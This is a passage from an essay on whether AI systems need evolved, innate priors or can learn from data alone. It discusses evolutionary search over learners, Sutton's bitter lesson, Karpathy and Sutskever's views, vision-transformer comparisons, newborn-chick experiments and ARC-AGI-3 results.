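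Hamidi and Deacon also question whether one number can represent what an animal needs. Many bodily states have lethal limits, so a drive may work more like a condition to satisfy than a quantity to maximise. Suppose that an hour of foraging brings one meal and a 2% risk of death, an hour of resting brings neither, and an animal can accept an average risk of at most 1% per hour. Its best plan is to forage half the time. But a reward equal to meals minus a fixed penalty for risk would make foraging always better than resting, always worse, or exactly as good, so an equal mixture could never be the single best choice. A search limited to rewards of this form would miss such a drive, however many lifetimes it simulated.

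Habitats' freedom is also a drawback for a designer with a particular purpose, because a reward can pass its test without being useful to anyone. Dupoux and colleagues keep a fitness function, so someone must decide what to measure. That may be easier than writing a reward, since the measure can be simple and can be taken only at the end of a life. But if the measure is wrong, the search will find rewards and priors that serve the wrong purpose.

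### When learning replaces innate skill

*Relocating Nonlinearity* (Le, 2026) reports an experiment in which an outer loop rarely turned learned skills into innate ones when learning was powerful and carried no penalty. Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, by contrast, might suggest that this change happens gradually.

Le used genetic programming to evolve small computer programs. Each program's output went to a separate learner, which used it to predict the answer to the problem, whereas in ordinary genetic programming the output is itself the answer. The learner started afresh with each program, so no learning carried over from one program to the next. The program thus served as innate structure, and selection favoured programs that helped the learner do well.

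One task, called parity, was to decide whether the number of ones among four binary inputs was odd or even. During evolution, the best program's innate accuracy, measured without the learner, fell from 0.713 to 0.394, while its accuracy with the learner rose to 1.000.

The program can leave the hardest part of the parity task to the learner. It only has to do the easy part, adding up the ones. The total is a poor answer by itself, but a flexible learner can use it to work out which totals are odd. When Le used a learner that could fit only straight lines, every successful program had to handle the full complexity of the task itself. On the hardest version of parity, programs paired with more flexible learners succeeded about four times as often and were much simpler.

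Le examined 63 combinations of problem and learner. In 44 of them, the programs came to depend more on the learner over time. Innate ability replaced learning in only four, and three of those used ordinary genetic programming with no separate learner.

Le explains the result with an idea from the researcher Giles Mayley. Learning helps evolution by rewarding partial solutions, but it also hides innate weaknesses, because an organism that can learn a skill quickly loses little by being born without it. Innate skill therefore evolves only if having to learn is enough of a disadvantage. Le's programs faced no penalty for learning, whereas animals spend time and energy on it and are exposed to danger in the meantime. Zador's imaginary species, for example, needed a month to catch up and lost many of its young.

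A designer can influence what kind of prior the search finds by choosing when to score the agent. Shuvaev and colleagues scored their network before training and obtained innate skill. A score taken only at the end of life would favour agents that eventually learn well, however badly they began. Dupoux and colleagues propose a score that covers the agent's whole life, which could penalise early mistakes. Penalising them would matter for a robot that might break itself while learning to walk, but much less for a program that can practise safely in simulation.

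### The cost of searching over lifetimes

The main objection to this approach is the amount of computation it needs, since each lifetime gives the outer loop only one data point. Dupoux and colleagues expect a search to need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of learning experiences, or at least a trillion in all. The simulated worlds would also have to be realistic and run much faster than real time.

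Even simple searches can be large. Petrowski and Gašić tested 312,130 candidate rewards for each world, with 300 lives per candidate. That is about 94 million lives and, in the world where the food moved, about 470 billion steps. Each world had only 49 squares, and they searched over only a handful of weights and settings.

In their 2012 paper *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to simulate a billion years of nervous-system evolution in one year. The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much detail a simulated neuron needs. In a 2020 report on AI timelines, Ajeya Cotra estimated that animals' nervous systems performed about 10⁴¹ operations in total over evolutionary history. The largest AI training runs of 2025 are estimated to have used around 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations,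 at least a hundred trillion times fewer than Cotra's figure.

These figures are a poor guide to what a designer would need, because evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. As Shulman and Bostrom note, it also selected for traits such as resistance to parasites, and each generation took time to grow up. A designer can select directly for learning ability and stop testing unpromising learners early. However, the estimates could also be too low. We could only be asking the question on a planet where intelligence had evolved, so its appearance on Earth does not show that a search of this size would usually succeed.

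A designer can also let agents inherit what their parents learned. Hinton and Nowlan explained that this is so hard in nature because it would require finding the genetic changes that would produce the learned connections, and the path from genes to brain is far too complicated to reverse. A computer can copy the connections directly. Bai, Cheng and Jin (2023), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, call it inefficient to restart every generation from random connections, because each restart throws away knowledge. They describe population-based training, in which agents that perform worse copy the connections and learning settings of better ones, with small random changes to the settings.

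Letting agents inherit finished skills saves a lot of training, but it changes what the search selects for. Bai and colleagues note that population-based training can discard "late bloomers", agents that improve slowly at first but would eventually do best. An agent that inherits finished skills also has less need for a good starting point for learning, which is what the outer loop was supposed to find.

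Another way to save computation is to get more information from each life. Natural selection uses only the number of offspring an organism left. A designer who can calculate how a small change to the starting point would have affected the agent's errors can use one life to work out how to adjust thousands of numbers at once. McCoy and Griffiths used this approach to give their network a prior for language. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a similar method to search for a learning rule, and agents using the resulting rule outperformed agents using established hand-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games. Such calculations become difficult when lives are long or networks are large, which is why Dupoux and colleagues still regard scale as a serious obstacle.

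Dupoux and colleagues also suggest an evolutionary curriculum, which begins with simple, predictable worlds and gradually makes them more varied. Systems A, B and M could then develop together, and the search would not spend its early generations in worlds where every agent failed. A compact code also reduces the space to search, and language models can propose better changes than random mutation would. But each of these methods depends on the designer's judgement or on knowledge people have already written down. Some researchers go further and treat pretraining on human data as a substitute for evolution, which would leave much less for an outer loop to find.

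## The case for general learning from data

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case against building knowledge into machines in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use more computation eventually beat those that rely on human knowledge. If he is right, designers who copy an animal's innate knowledge are likely to waste their time.

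### Sutton's bitter lesson

Sutton draws on four fields, including chess and Go. Many chess researchers tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later, when programs combined search with a value function they had learned by playing against themselves.

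In the 1970s the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others relied on statistical models that needed more computation and less knowledge, and won. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges or simple solid shapes. Neural networks have replaced those programs, and Sutton notes that the networks keep only convolution and a few related assumptions.

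In Sutton's account, researchers repeatedly build knowledge into their systems. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who use search or learning on a larger scale. He thinks researchers keep making this mistake because they plan as if their computing power will stay the same, although computing power gets much cheaper within a few years.

Suppose that built-in knowledge is worth a tenfold increase in computing power, and that the power a given budget can buy doubles every eighteen months. A general method would reach the knowledge-based program's original level after about five years (1.5 × log₂10). But the knowledge-based program can run on the faster computers too, and if both methods gained equally from them, it would always stay ahead. Sutton's argument depends on built-in knowledge making a method worse at using extra computation. He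 says it tends to do so by making methods more complicated. He adds that researchers who spend years on built-in knowledge become attached to it and have less time for anything else.

Sutton also advises against building in simple ideas about space, objects, agents or symmetries, because the real world is too complicated for them. He would build in only methods that can discover such ideas. Marcus's candidates for innate machinery include several of these ideas.

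His evidence is a set of historical examples he chose himself. He later called the lesson an observation about one seventy-year period, which need not hold for the next seventy.

### Learning from experience

Many researchers cite the bitter lesson in support of large language models, which improve with more computation. Sutton is less sure that they fit it. In September 2025 he told Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that these models use huge amounts of computation but are also a way of building in a lot of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

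Such a system would receive sensations and rewards and take actions throughout its life. It would have a policy, a value function, a perception component that works out what situation it is in, and a model that predicts the consequences of its actions. It could test its knowledge by comparing its predictions with what happened. Sutton thinks language models lack this kind of test, because a normal conversation doesn't reveal what the right reply would have been. He therefore denies that pretraining on text gives them a true prior, since a prior has to be a first guess that can turn out right or wrong.

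Patel objected that a model trained on text already gets some answers right, so it has successes to learn from when it begins to act. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge could work in principle but had always turned out badly in practice. He suspected that people get locked into the approach.

Sutton objects mainly to built-in knowledge, since he does allow for drives. He told Patel that a squirrel's reward might have to do with nuts, and that animals in general seek pleasure and avoid pain. He would add a reward for coming to understand the environment better.

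By 2026, Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, so an agent can have only a rough picture of the world and must keep adjusting that picture to the part it is in. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet.

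This is also why both men reject synthetic data, which engineers produce with programs, as a way around the limits of human text. Javed asked how anyone would produce the right data for a drone that navigates by echolocation, as a bat does, before human experts had worked out how to do it. When an interviewer pointed out that some companies train self-driving cars mainly in simulation, Javed replied that engineers have to keep correcting the simulation when it differs from the road, and that an agent should learn to make and correct its own simulations.

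Sutton now states the lesson more gently than many of his followers do. He told Sequoia Capital, "There's nothing wrong with prior knowledge," and suggested that future robots could start as copies of experienced ones. Javed accepts any amount of pretraining as long as the system keeps learning afterwards.

Continual learning is difficult because training a network on a new example can overwrite what it has already learned. Sutton and Javed would give every connection its own learning rate and let the network learn those rates, so that most connections would barely change. They would also keep adding new units with random connections. The learned rates would be a bias in the rules of learning that the system acquired from its own experience. Sutton hopes to show within a couple of years that this works, so for now the case for the design rests on earlier successes such as AlphaZero.

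### Karpathy's comparison of pretraining with evolution

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and early member of OpenAI, thinks the bitter lesson is correct but treats it as an ideal that engineers may never fully reach. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, a response to Sutton's interview with Patel, Karpathy (2025) asks whether any single algorithm could learn everything from its own experience. People who think so usually cite AlphaZero and animals, but he doubts both examples.

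Karpathy considers Go too simple to tell us much, since it is a closed game with fixed rules. He also thinks animals do not start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes. If it began by trying actions at random, as an untrained reinforcement learner does, its muscles would only twitch. He concludes that evolution, as an outer loop, has given the zebra a brain that already almost works. He thinks much of what looks like learning in animals is maturation, and most of the rest is fine-tuning.

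Engineers cannot rerun evolution, but they can pretrain a network on text from the internet. Karpathy calls pretraining "our crappy evolution." The network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, which gives its billions of connection strengths a useful starting point. Engineers can then improve the network with reinforcement learning.

Karpathy had seen the need for a starting point at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. He told Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that the project came far too early because an agent that presses keys at random hardly ever earns a reward. Suppose a task takes ten correct actions in a row, each chosen from a hundred options. An agent that chooses at random succeeds once in 10²⁰ attempts. If pretraining raises its chance of choosing each action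 correctly to one half, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, which is frequent enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

Patel doubted the comparison with evolution. He thought the genomic bottleneck meant that evolution must supply a way of finding knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. By his figures, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 stores about 0.07 bits for each of the 15 trillion pieces of text in its training data, or about 10¹² bits in total. That is well over a hundred times what the human genome can hold by Zador's figures.

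Karpathy agreed that this objection was fair. He thinks pretraining both stores facts and builds circuits for learning and solving problems. These circuits let a model pick up a new pattern from the text it is given without changing its connection strengths. He would like to remove much of the stored knowledge and keep the circuits, which he calls the "cognitive core".

He thinks too much knowledge can get in a model's way. In October 2025 he had just finished a program that ran on eight processors at once. He had written his own method for keeping the processors in step, but coding models kept suggesting the standard one. The standard method had probably appeared so often in their training data that his code could not outweigh it, much as a few worthless plants could not change the mind of a forager with a strong prior.

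Sutton and Karpathy both say that today's language models depend heavily on people, and that animals, unlike networks in pretraining, do not learn from examples of the correct output. But Sutton objects to building on human data because it is limited and carries human biases, while Karpathy sees no other practical way to begin. They also disagree about what engineers can learn from animals. Sutton thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, and he stresses that infants wave their hands and move their eyes with no example to copy. Karpathy replies that a squirrel's brain is the product of a long evolutionary search that engineers cannot repeat.

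Both could be partly right, since a squirrel could inherit a great deal and still learn by trial and error all its life. Karpathy goes further, saying people use reinforcement learning mostly for movements, such as throwing a ball through a hoop, and hardly at all for solving problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, disagrees, because he finds he predicts people's behaviour better when he assumes they do use it to solve problems. Neither man offers more than informal evidence.

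### A test with images

In image recognition, researchers can compare networks that have more built-in structure with networks that have less. Convolutional networks have two built-in assumptions. They look at small patches of an image (locality) and treat every patch alike (translation symmetry).

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, tested a network with much less of this structure, the vision transformer. It cuts an image into square patches and treats them like the words in a sentence. An image of H by W pixels, cut into patches P pixels wide, gives

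N = HW / P²

patches, so a 224-by-224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. Every patch can draw on information from every other patch. When training starts, the network has no information about which patches are neighbours, so it has to learn this from the images. Some structure remains, because the designers chose to cut the image into patches and the network processes each patch with the same connection strengths.

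When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained vision transformers only on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs, the transformers scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. But transformers first trained on 303 million images and then fine-tuned on ImageNet did better than the best convolutional network trained on the same images, and needed much less computation. The researchers concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

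Later results suggest that this conclusion was too strong. According to *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), an updated convolutional network performed as well as or better than Swin Transformers of similar size, even after pretraining on a large dataset. But Swin Transformers have some locality built in, so this was not a test against a network with very little structure. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues pretrained a family of convolutional networks called NFNets on about four billion labelled images and compared them with plain vision transformers. The table shows both sets of results. A TPU is a type of Google chip, and a version 4 core has roughly twice the theoretical speed of a version 3 core.

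| Year | Network | Type | Images in pretraining set | Pretraining time (core-hours) | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 303 million | 16,000 (TPU v3) | 87.8% |
| 2020 | ViT-H/14 | Transformer | 303 million | 60,000 (TPU v3) | 88.6% |
| 2020 | BiT-L | Convolutional | 303 million | 238,000 (TPU v3) | 87.5% |
| 2023 | ViT-g/14 | Transformer | about 3 billion | 120,000 (TPU v4, estimated) | 90.2% |
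| 2023 | ViT-G/14 | Transformer | about 3 billion | 280,000 (TPU v4, estimated) | 90.5% |
| 2023 | NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | about 4 billion | 110,000 (TPU v4) | 90.3% |

The networks' training also differed, so small gaps in the table mean little. The NFNets had a speed advantage because their designers had optimised them for the newer chip. Even so, transformers no longer had the large advantage in computation that they had in 2020.

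Smith and colleagues say their result "reinforces the bitter lesson", because data and computation mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. Pretraining raised accuracy by several points over the 86.8% reached by the best published NFNet without extra data, while the choice of design changed it by a few tenths of a point. But the result counts against Sutton's claim that built-in knowledge eventually holds a system back, because convolution helped when images were scarce and did no measurable harm when there were billions of them.

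A correct prior likewise helped the forager mostly at the start, but a false assumption in the wiring could limit a network however much data it received. Smith and colleagues mention that transformers keep one practical advantage, since designers can use similar components for images, text and other kinds of data.

### What the bitter lesson leaves standing

Defenders of innate biases can reply that Sutton argues against knowledge that people write by hand. He wants the search for good solutions to be "by our methods, not by us". Evolution fits that description, and so does an outer loop that finds its own priors, as Dupoux and colleagues propose. Sutton's argument is therefore a reason to doubt that researchers can pick out the right biases and write them into a machine, but not a reason to think that animals' biases are bad. This doubt is a serious problem for Marcus's list of innate concepts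 but less of one for Byrnes, because Sutton also expects a learner to have a reward that it did not learn.

Sutton also admits that today's networks depend heavily on their designers. He told Patel that the standard training method does nothing to make a network generalise well, and that the networks that do generalise well do so because researchers kept trying designs until they found one that worked. Convolution is one such design. Until someone automates this search, people will go on supplying priors, even if only a few.

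Someone who shares Sutton's view could answer that even a prior found by search loses its value as computers improve. With enough practice, for example, the agent in the grid with food and water could have learned to drink even if it was rewarded only for eating. This answer is convincing where practice is quick and safe, as in a game or a simulation, but weaker for a robot that could break itself or for Marcus's young ibex on a cliff.

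Another reply is that a model trained on human text already picks up evolved biases. People write a lot about food, danger, love and status because they care about these things, and a model has to learn these patterns to predict what people will write. Karpathy describes language models as imperfect copies of humanity, because people also write the examples used in fine-tuning and design the tasks used in reinforcement learning. Sutton could accept all of this, since human bias is one of his reasons for wanting machines to learn from experience instead of from human text.

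It is unclear how many human biases reach a model in this way, and neither Karpathy nor Sutton offers a measurement. Some probably do not, since a model can predict a sentence about hunger without having a hunger drive. Karpathy told Patel that current models seem to have no equivalent of the amygdala and other old parts of the brain that he associates with emotions and instincts. Documents also contain little about how to move a muscle, so training on documents alone would not give a robot the zebra's ability to run.

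## Whether inherited structure explains why animals learn fast

People can learn many skills from far fewer examples than machines need. If inherited knowledge about the world explains this, designers have a reason to build similar knowledge into machines. But Sutskever argued in his November 2025 interview with Patel that people have a better general method of learning, in which case designers should look for that method.

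### Sutskever's argument from recent skills

Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain some fast learning. Our ancestors had to see, hear and move for hundreds of millions of years, so we may have inherited very good priors for those skills. Robots can become dexterous after a huge amount of training in simulation, but he thinks they are far from learning a new manual skill in the real world as quickly as people do. He also cites an example, which he attributes to LeCun, of teenagers learning to drive in about ten hours. Sutskever believes he could already recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five, although he had spent most of his life in his parents' house. An evolved prior for vision could explain this too.

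Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have given people a prior for them, yet people learn them well. Sutskever concludes that people "might have just better machine learning, period." He agrees that current models are better than the average person at both, but thinks the average person is still better at learning them. He has ideas about what makes human learning better but declines to describe them. He also acknowledges that neurons might do more computation than researchers think, which would make human learning harder to copy.

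A recently invented skill can still depend on evolved abilities. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) summarises core knowledge, the theory behind Spelke's work on infants, in which later learning builds on a few early systems, such as those for objects and number. A child learning arithmetic might use an inherited sense of number, and a programmer might track a variable much as people track an object. The theory does not include an estimate of how much these systems speed up learning.

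People invented mathematical notation and programming languages for other people to use, and over generations they kept the symbols and teaching methods that students could follow. Mathematics may therefore suit human brains even if evolution had no time to adapt them to it. Even so, people don't learn mathematics especially quickly, since most children need years of lessons before they can do algebra.

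Even if Sutskever is right that people have a better learning method, that method presumably evolved, which would make it an innate bias in the rules of learning. His argument therefore counts against inherited knowledge of particular subjects but not against inherited structure in general. The argument is also compatible with Zador's claim that the genome contains compact rules, because a general learning method might take up little space in the genome.

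Comparing how fast people and machines learn is hard because they start with different experience. A sixteen-year-old who learns to drive in ten hours has already spent sixteen years watching things move. A fair test would give an animal and a machine the same experience from the beginning.

### Chicks and networks with the same view

Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University controls what newborn chicks see from the moment they hatch. In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) used data from 35 chicks that hatched in darkness and then lived alone in chambers with screens on two walls. For the first week, each chick saw only one object, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees every six seconds. The laboratory used two objects and showed each from either the front or the side.

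In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object and the other an unfamiliar one. The familiar object appeared in twelve ranges of view, eleven of them new to the chick. The experimenters counted a trial as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar object. The chicks could not succeed just by matching images, because the unfamiliar object usually looked more like what they had seen in the first week. As a group, they recognised their object from the new views as well as the old one.

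To give networks the same kind of experience, the researchers built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and recorded what a simulated animal would see as it moved around. They trained networks on these images without labels and then froze the connection strengths. To test recognition, they trained a simple classifier to use each network's output to tell the two objects apart in eleven ranges of view, and tested it on the twelfth. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Convolutional networks trained with five methods scored between 68.5% and 82.6% after training on 10,000 images.

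The researchers also varied the number of convolutional layers, each of which adds more built-in structure.

| Convolutional network | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 34 layers | 76.1% | 80.3% |
| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 4 layers, trained to link successive views | 52.5% | 77.2% |

Built-in structure could partly replace learning. The largest network did well before it had learned anything, while the smallest started close to chance and learned most of what it needed. But the network with the most structure did not end up with the highest accuracy.

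The four-layer network learned by treating views less than about a third of a second apart as views of the same thing. The researchers then trained vision transformers in this way. Transformers do not have convolution's built-in assumptions about space, but they matched or exceeded the chicks' accuracy. Nearly all the models that learned from successive views also found the same views easy or hard as the chicks did. Convolution still gave an advantage of 7.3 percentage points, according to Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*

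These results suggest that a learner can come to recognise an object from new angles without innate knowledge of objects, but they do not show that chicks learn this way. The test also helped the networks, because the classifier received labelled pictures of both objects from many angles. The 2024 study therefore included a test of recognition without labels, which a network passed if it reconstructed pictures of the familiar object more accurately than pictures of the other object. The convolutional network and three of the four sizes of transformer passed.

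### How much data a newborn gets

The chicks saw only one object, but they saw it many times. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a visual system learns from about ten images a second, or 36,000 an hour. At that rate, a chick that slept half the time would take in about three million images in its first week. The networks never received more than 80,000 different images, but in the 2023 study each transformer went through its images 100 times, for a total of up to eight million presentations. Whether the networks needed less data than the chicks therefore depends on how much a repeated image counts.

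By the same estimate, a five-year-old awake twelve hours a day has taken in almost 800 million images. Sutskever was impressed that he could recognise cars at that age after seeing so few different places, but variety may matter less than he assumes. The 2024 study also trained networks on footage from cameras that adults wore during everyday activities. Overall, these networks did about as well on the chicks' test as networks trained in the bare chamber, though some did better and some did worse.

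Young animals may have much more data than the number of objects they have seen suggests, which weakens the case for an evolved prior for recognising objects. This does less to explain a colt's first steps, since a colt has only hours to practise.

A network can also match an animal's accuracy without learning as the animal does. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports three experiments in which chicks learned to recognise objects with visible surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. In *Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* (2026), transformers that learned from successive views also failed with line drawings. Convolutional networks succeeded where the chicks had failed, so in this case convolution made them poorer models of how chicks learn.

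### What chicks have that the networks lacked

The networks in these comparisons learned from recorded images, but a chick decides where to go and what to look at. Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, put 312 simulated agents in the virtual chamber and let them control their own movements. Each agent had one of three forms of curiosity, which rewarded it for finding something new, and received no external reward.

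All the chicks imprinted on their object, but only 37% of the agents came to prefer theirs to a blank screen. In the recognition test, 87% of the chicks reliably chose their object across new views, compared with 5% of the agents. Another 21% of the agents preferred the unfamiliar object, which looked more like their training images. The chicks also behaved much more like one another than the agents did.

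The agents' visual networks had only two convolutional layers, which may explain some of the failures. Their rewards may explain others, because the agents sought novelty, while an imprinted chick keeps returning to a familiar object. The chick seems to inherit a drive to stay close to the object, which also gives it more views to learn from. The experiment therefore supports Marblestone's suggestion that the right innate training signals help animals learn. The evidence would be stronger if the experiment had also included agents with a drive to stay near familiar things.

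Another experiment from the laboratory gives clearer evidence of innate structure. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, tested whether chicks expect an object to keep existing when they can't see it. They raised eight chicks in a virtual world where nothing went behind anything else. When the familiar object then moved behind one of two screens, all eight chicks spent more time near that screen during the first minute. In a harder test, a screen moved in front of the object and then carried it out of sight to one side. Seven of the eight chicks passed.

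The researchers then raised four chicks in a world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other. Four more chicks saw it come out from behind the same screen, as it would in nature. Both patterns were equally predictable, and each chick saw thousands of examples. In the test, the object stayed hidden. All eight chicks spent more time near the screen where it had disappeared, including the four that had always seen it come out from behind the other screen.

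This bias seems even stronger than that of the forager whose prior counted as 2,000 trials. Three thousand failures would have lowered that forager's estimate from 0.90 to 0.36, but the chicks behaved as if they had learned nothing from the opposing evidence. Queen Mary University of London describes most early predispositions as weak and easily changed, so object permanence may be unusual.

The bias might come from learning before hatching. Waves of activity spread across the retina while a chick is still in the egg, and each wave holds together and moves along a continuous path, as an object does. Wood and colleagues suggest that the brain learns from these waves using a rule that strengthens connections between cells that fire in close succession. The bias may then become fixed when a critical period ends. If so, the genome would only need to produce the waves, the learning rule and the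 time limit, rather than describe objects. These are the sort of compact instructions that Zador has in mind.

A chick could, however, pass the second experiment more simply, by going to the place where it last saw the object, without expecting the object to be there. Chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place do worse on tests of object permanence, so experience matters too. The experiment had only four chicks in each group, too few to measure small effects of experience.

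### An evolved advantage that appears only with training

Evolution could also speed up learning without giving a newborn any visible skill. Benjamin Midler and Alejandro Pan Vazquez looked for this effect in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, first posted in 2025. They trained each network briefly and scored it, then bred the next generation from the best three. The offspring inherited their parents' starting connection strengths with small random changes, but nothing the parents had learned. The researchers call this evolutionary conditioning.

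One task was to keep a pole balanced for up to 1,000 steps. After 2,000 generations, the evolved networks managed about five steps, no better than untrained networks. Yet the evolved networks' choices of left or right agreed more often than chance would predict with those of networks that could do the task.

The other task was to learn facts about plants and animals, such as that a canary can fly and sing. Again, the evolved networks performed no better at first. But networks that had evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148 passes through the data to train fully, compared with 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. Shuvaev and colleagues, by contrast, found that inherited connection strengths gave networks a head start on photographs but did not make them learn faster.

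eLife published *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* in 2026, without revisions. In an accompanying assessment, the journal's editors called it a "useful investigation" that provides "incomplete evidence" and said it was unclear how far the models differed from earlier ones. One reviewer pointed out that Hinton and Nowlan's organisms also inherited a starting point but not what their parents had learned, and that a 2020 method called ES-MAML already combined evolution and training in nearly the same way.

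The other reviewer asked how much of the improvement came from selection and proposed a comparison without it. The size of the random changes shows why this matters. In the facts task, the first networks had connection strengths between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added random changes with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 4,000 generations without selection, these changes would build up to a standard deviation of

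0.01 × √4,000 ≈ 0.63.

The evolved networks might therefore have started with much larger connection strengths. Larger starting strengths alone can make a network learn faster, and can make it learn broad and narrow categories together instead of one after the other. The evolved networks showed both effects. A control experiment with randomly chosen parents would show whether selection contributed anything.

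Even if selection did cause the improvement, the networks evolved and learned on the same task. So the experiment cannot show whether evolution could produce a learner that is good at something its ancestors never did, as Sutskever's argument requires. One reviewer suggested evolving networks on many tasks and then measuring how quickly they learn a particular one. If that task were unlike any of the earlier ones, the experiment would be much closer to the case of mathematics.

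### What the ARC-AGI tests show about priors

In 2019, the computer scientist François Chollet designed a test that tries to separate the ability to learn from existing knowledge. He defined intelligence as the speed at which a system learns new tasks, given its experience and innate priors, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI), contains puzzles in which the test-taker must work out a rule from a few examples. The puzzles require no language or specialist facts, only core knowledge such as basic ideas of objects, number, space and goals. Children usually acquire this knowledge before they are four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), so it is a prior in the broad sense but not necessarily innate.

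The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. A player must discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve every game, while leading AI models scored below 1%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. At that point, someone who agreed with Marcus could have argued that machines needed built-in concepts of objects and space.

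The scores rose sharply within six months. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the same basic interface as other models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This interface lets a model keep written notes during a game. Astra scored 99.9% with a different interface that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. Much of its remaining difficulty therefore seems to have come from managing memory rather than from a lack of concepts.

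Other developers had already reached 100% on the public demonstration games by July, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. They used a program, Tycho, that can have a language model write a working model of a game, test it against what happens, and use it to plan. This result is weaker evidence about general learning because ARC Prize has not verified it and Tycho was designed for these games.

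Astra's result suggests that a machine can solve such tasks without hand-built priors about objects, number and space. The basic interface did not supply these concepts, but Astra kept notes on where objects were and how they interacted, in a shorthand it had made up. It may have practised on similar puzzles during training, but it would still have learned the concepts instead of receiving them from a programmer. This is evidence that a machine does not need Marcus's list, though innate concepts may still help an animal that has little time to learn.

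The result is also relevant to Sutskever's claim that people are better learners. With its memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and on average it used about half as many. So within a new game, it learned from less experience than people did. But the games are simple and predictable, and ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence.

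Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score also does not show that it can learn from as little data as a child, because the score counts only actions in the game and ignores everything the model learned beforehand. If a child hears ten million words a year, that makes forty million by the age of four. Llama 3, an older model, was trained on 15 trillion pieces of text, about 375,000 times as many. The comparison is rough, because children also learn from what they see and touch. The people who set the human standard also brought years of experience to the test, perhaps including video games. ARC-AGI-3 therefore compares two experienced players and does not measure how much either knew before gaining that experience.

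### An experiment that could decide

In *Solving the origins of knowledge*, from the International Congress of Infant Studies, Wood proposes a shared challenge for models of brain development, based on CASP, a competition to predict the shapes of proteins. Researchers would raise models in the same environments as newborn animals and check whether the models developed the same abilities. Wood expects models without innate knowledge to do well, and writes that such models already develop social behaviour and a sense of number.

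To test Sutskever's argument, the challenge would also need tasks for which evolution could not have prepared the animals. Researchers could record everything a chick sees and give a network the same images in the same order. Some chicks would see objects that behave naturally, and others would see objects that follow an equally predictable but invented rule. Chicks should learn both rules from fewer examples than the network if they have a better general way of learning, but only the natural rule if they rely on inherited expectations about objects. The object permanence experiment points towards inherited expectations, since chicks did not seem to learn the invented rule at all.

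Sutskever's claim is about people, who may be much more flexible learners than chicks. A human version of the experiment would train a network on recordings of what children see and hear in their early years, then give the network and the children the same lessons in several invented symbol systems. Some systems would follow rules that resemble counting or movement through space, while others would follow arbitrary rules of similar complexity. The recordings would leave out touch and the child's own choices, so a child's overall lead over the network would be hard to interpret. It would be more informative to compare the size of that lead between the two kinds of system. If children kept their lead when the rules were arbitrary, Sutskever's explanation would become much more likely. If they lost it, their speed at mathematics would probably come from older abilities reused for mathematics.

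## What evolved shortcuts cost when the environment changes

Some inherited biases, such as the one that guided Wood's chicks to hidden objects, are very hard to unlearn. This does an animal little harm while its surroundings resemble those of its ancestors. When the surroundings change, the bias no longer fits them, and the animal may follow it to its own harm. A designer who wants to copy an evolved bias needs to know how much harm this mismatch does and when learning would have worked better.

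### When a cue loses its meaning

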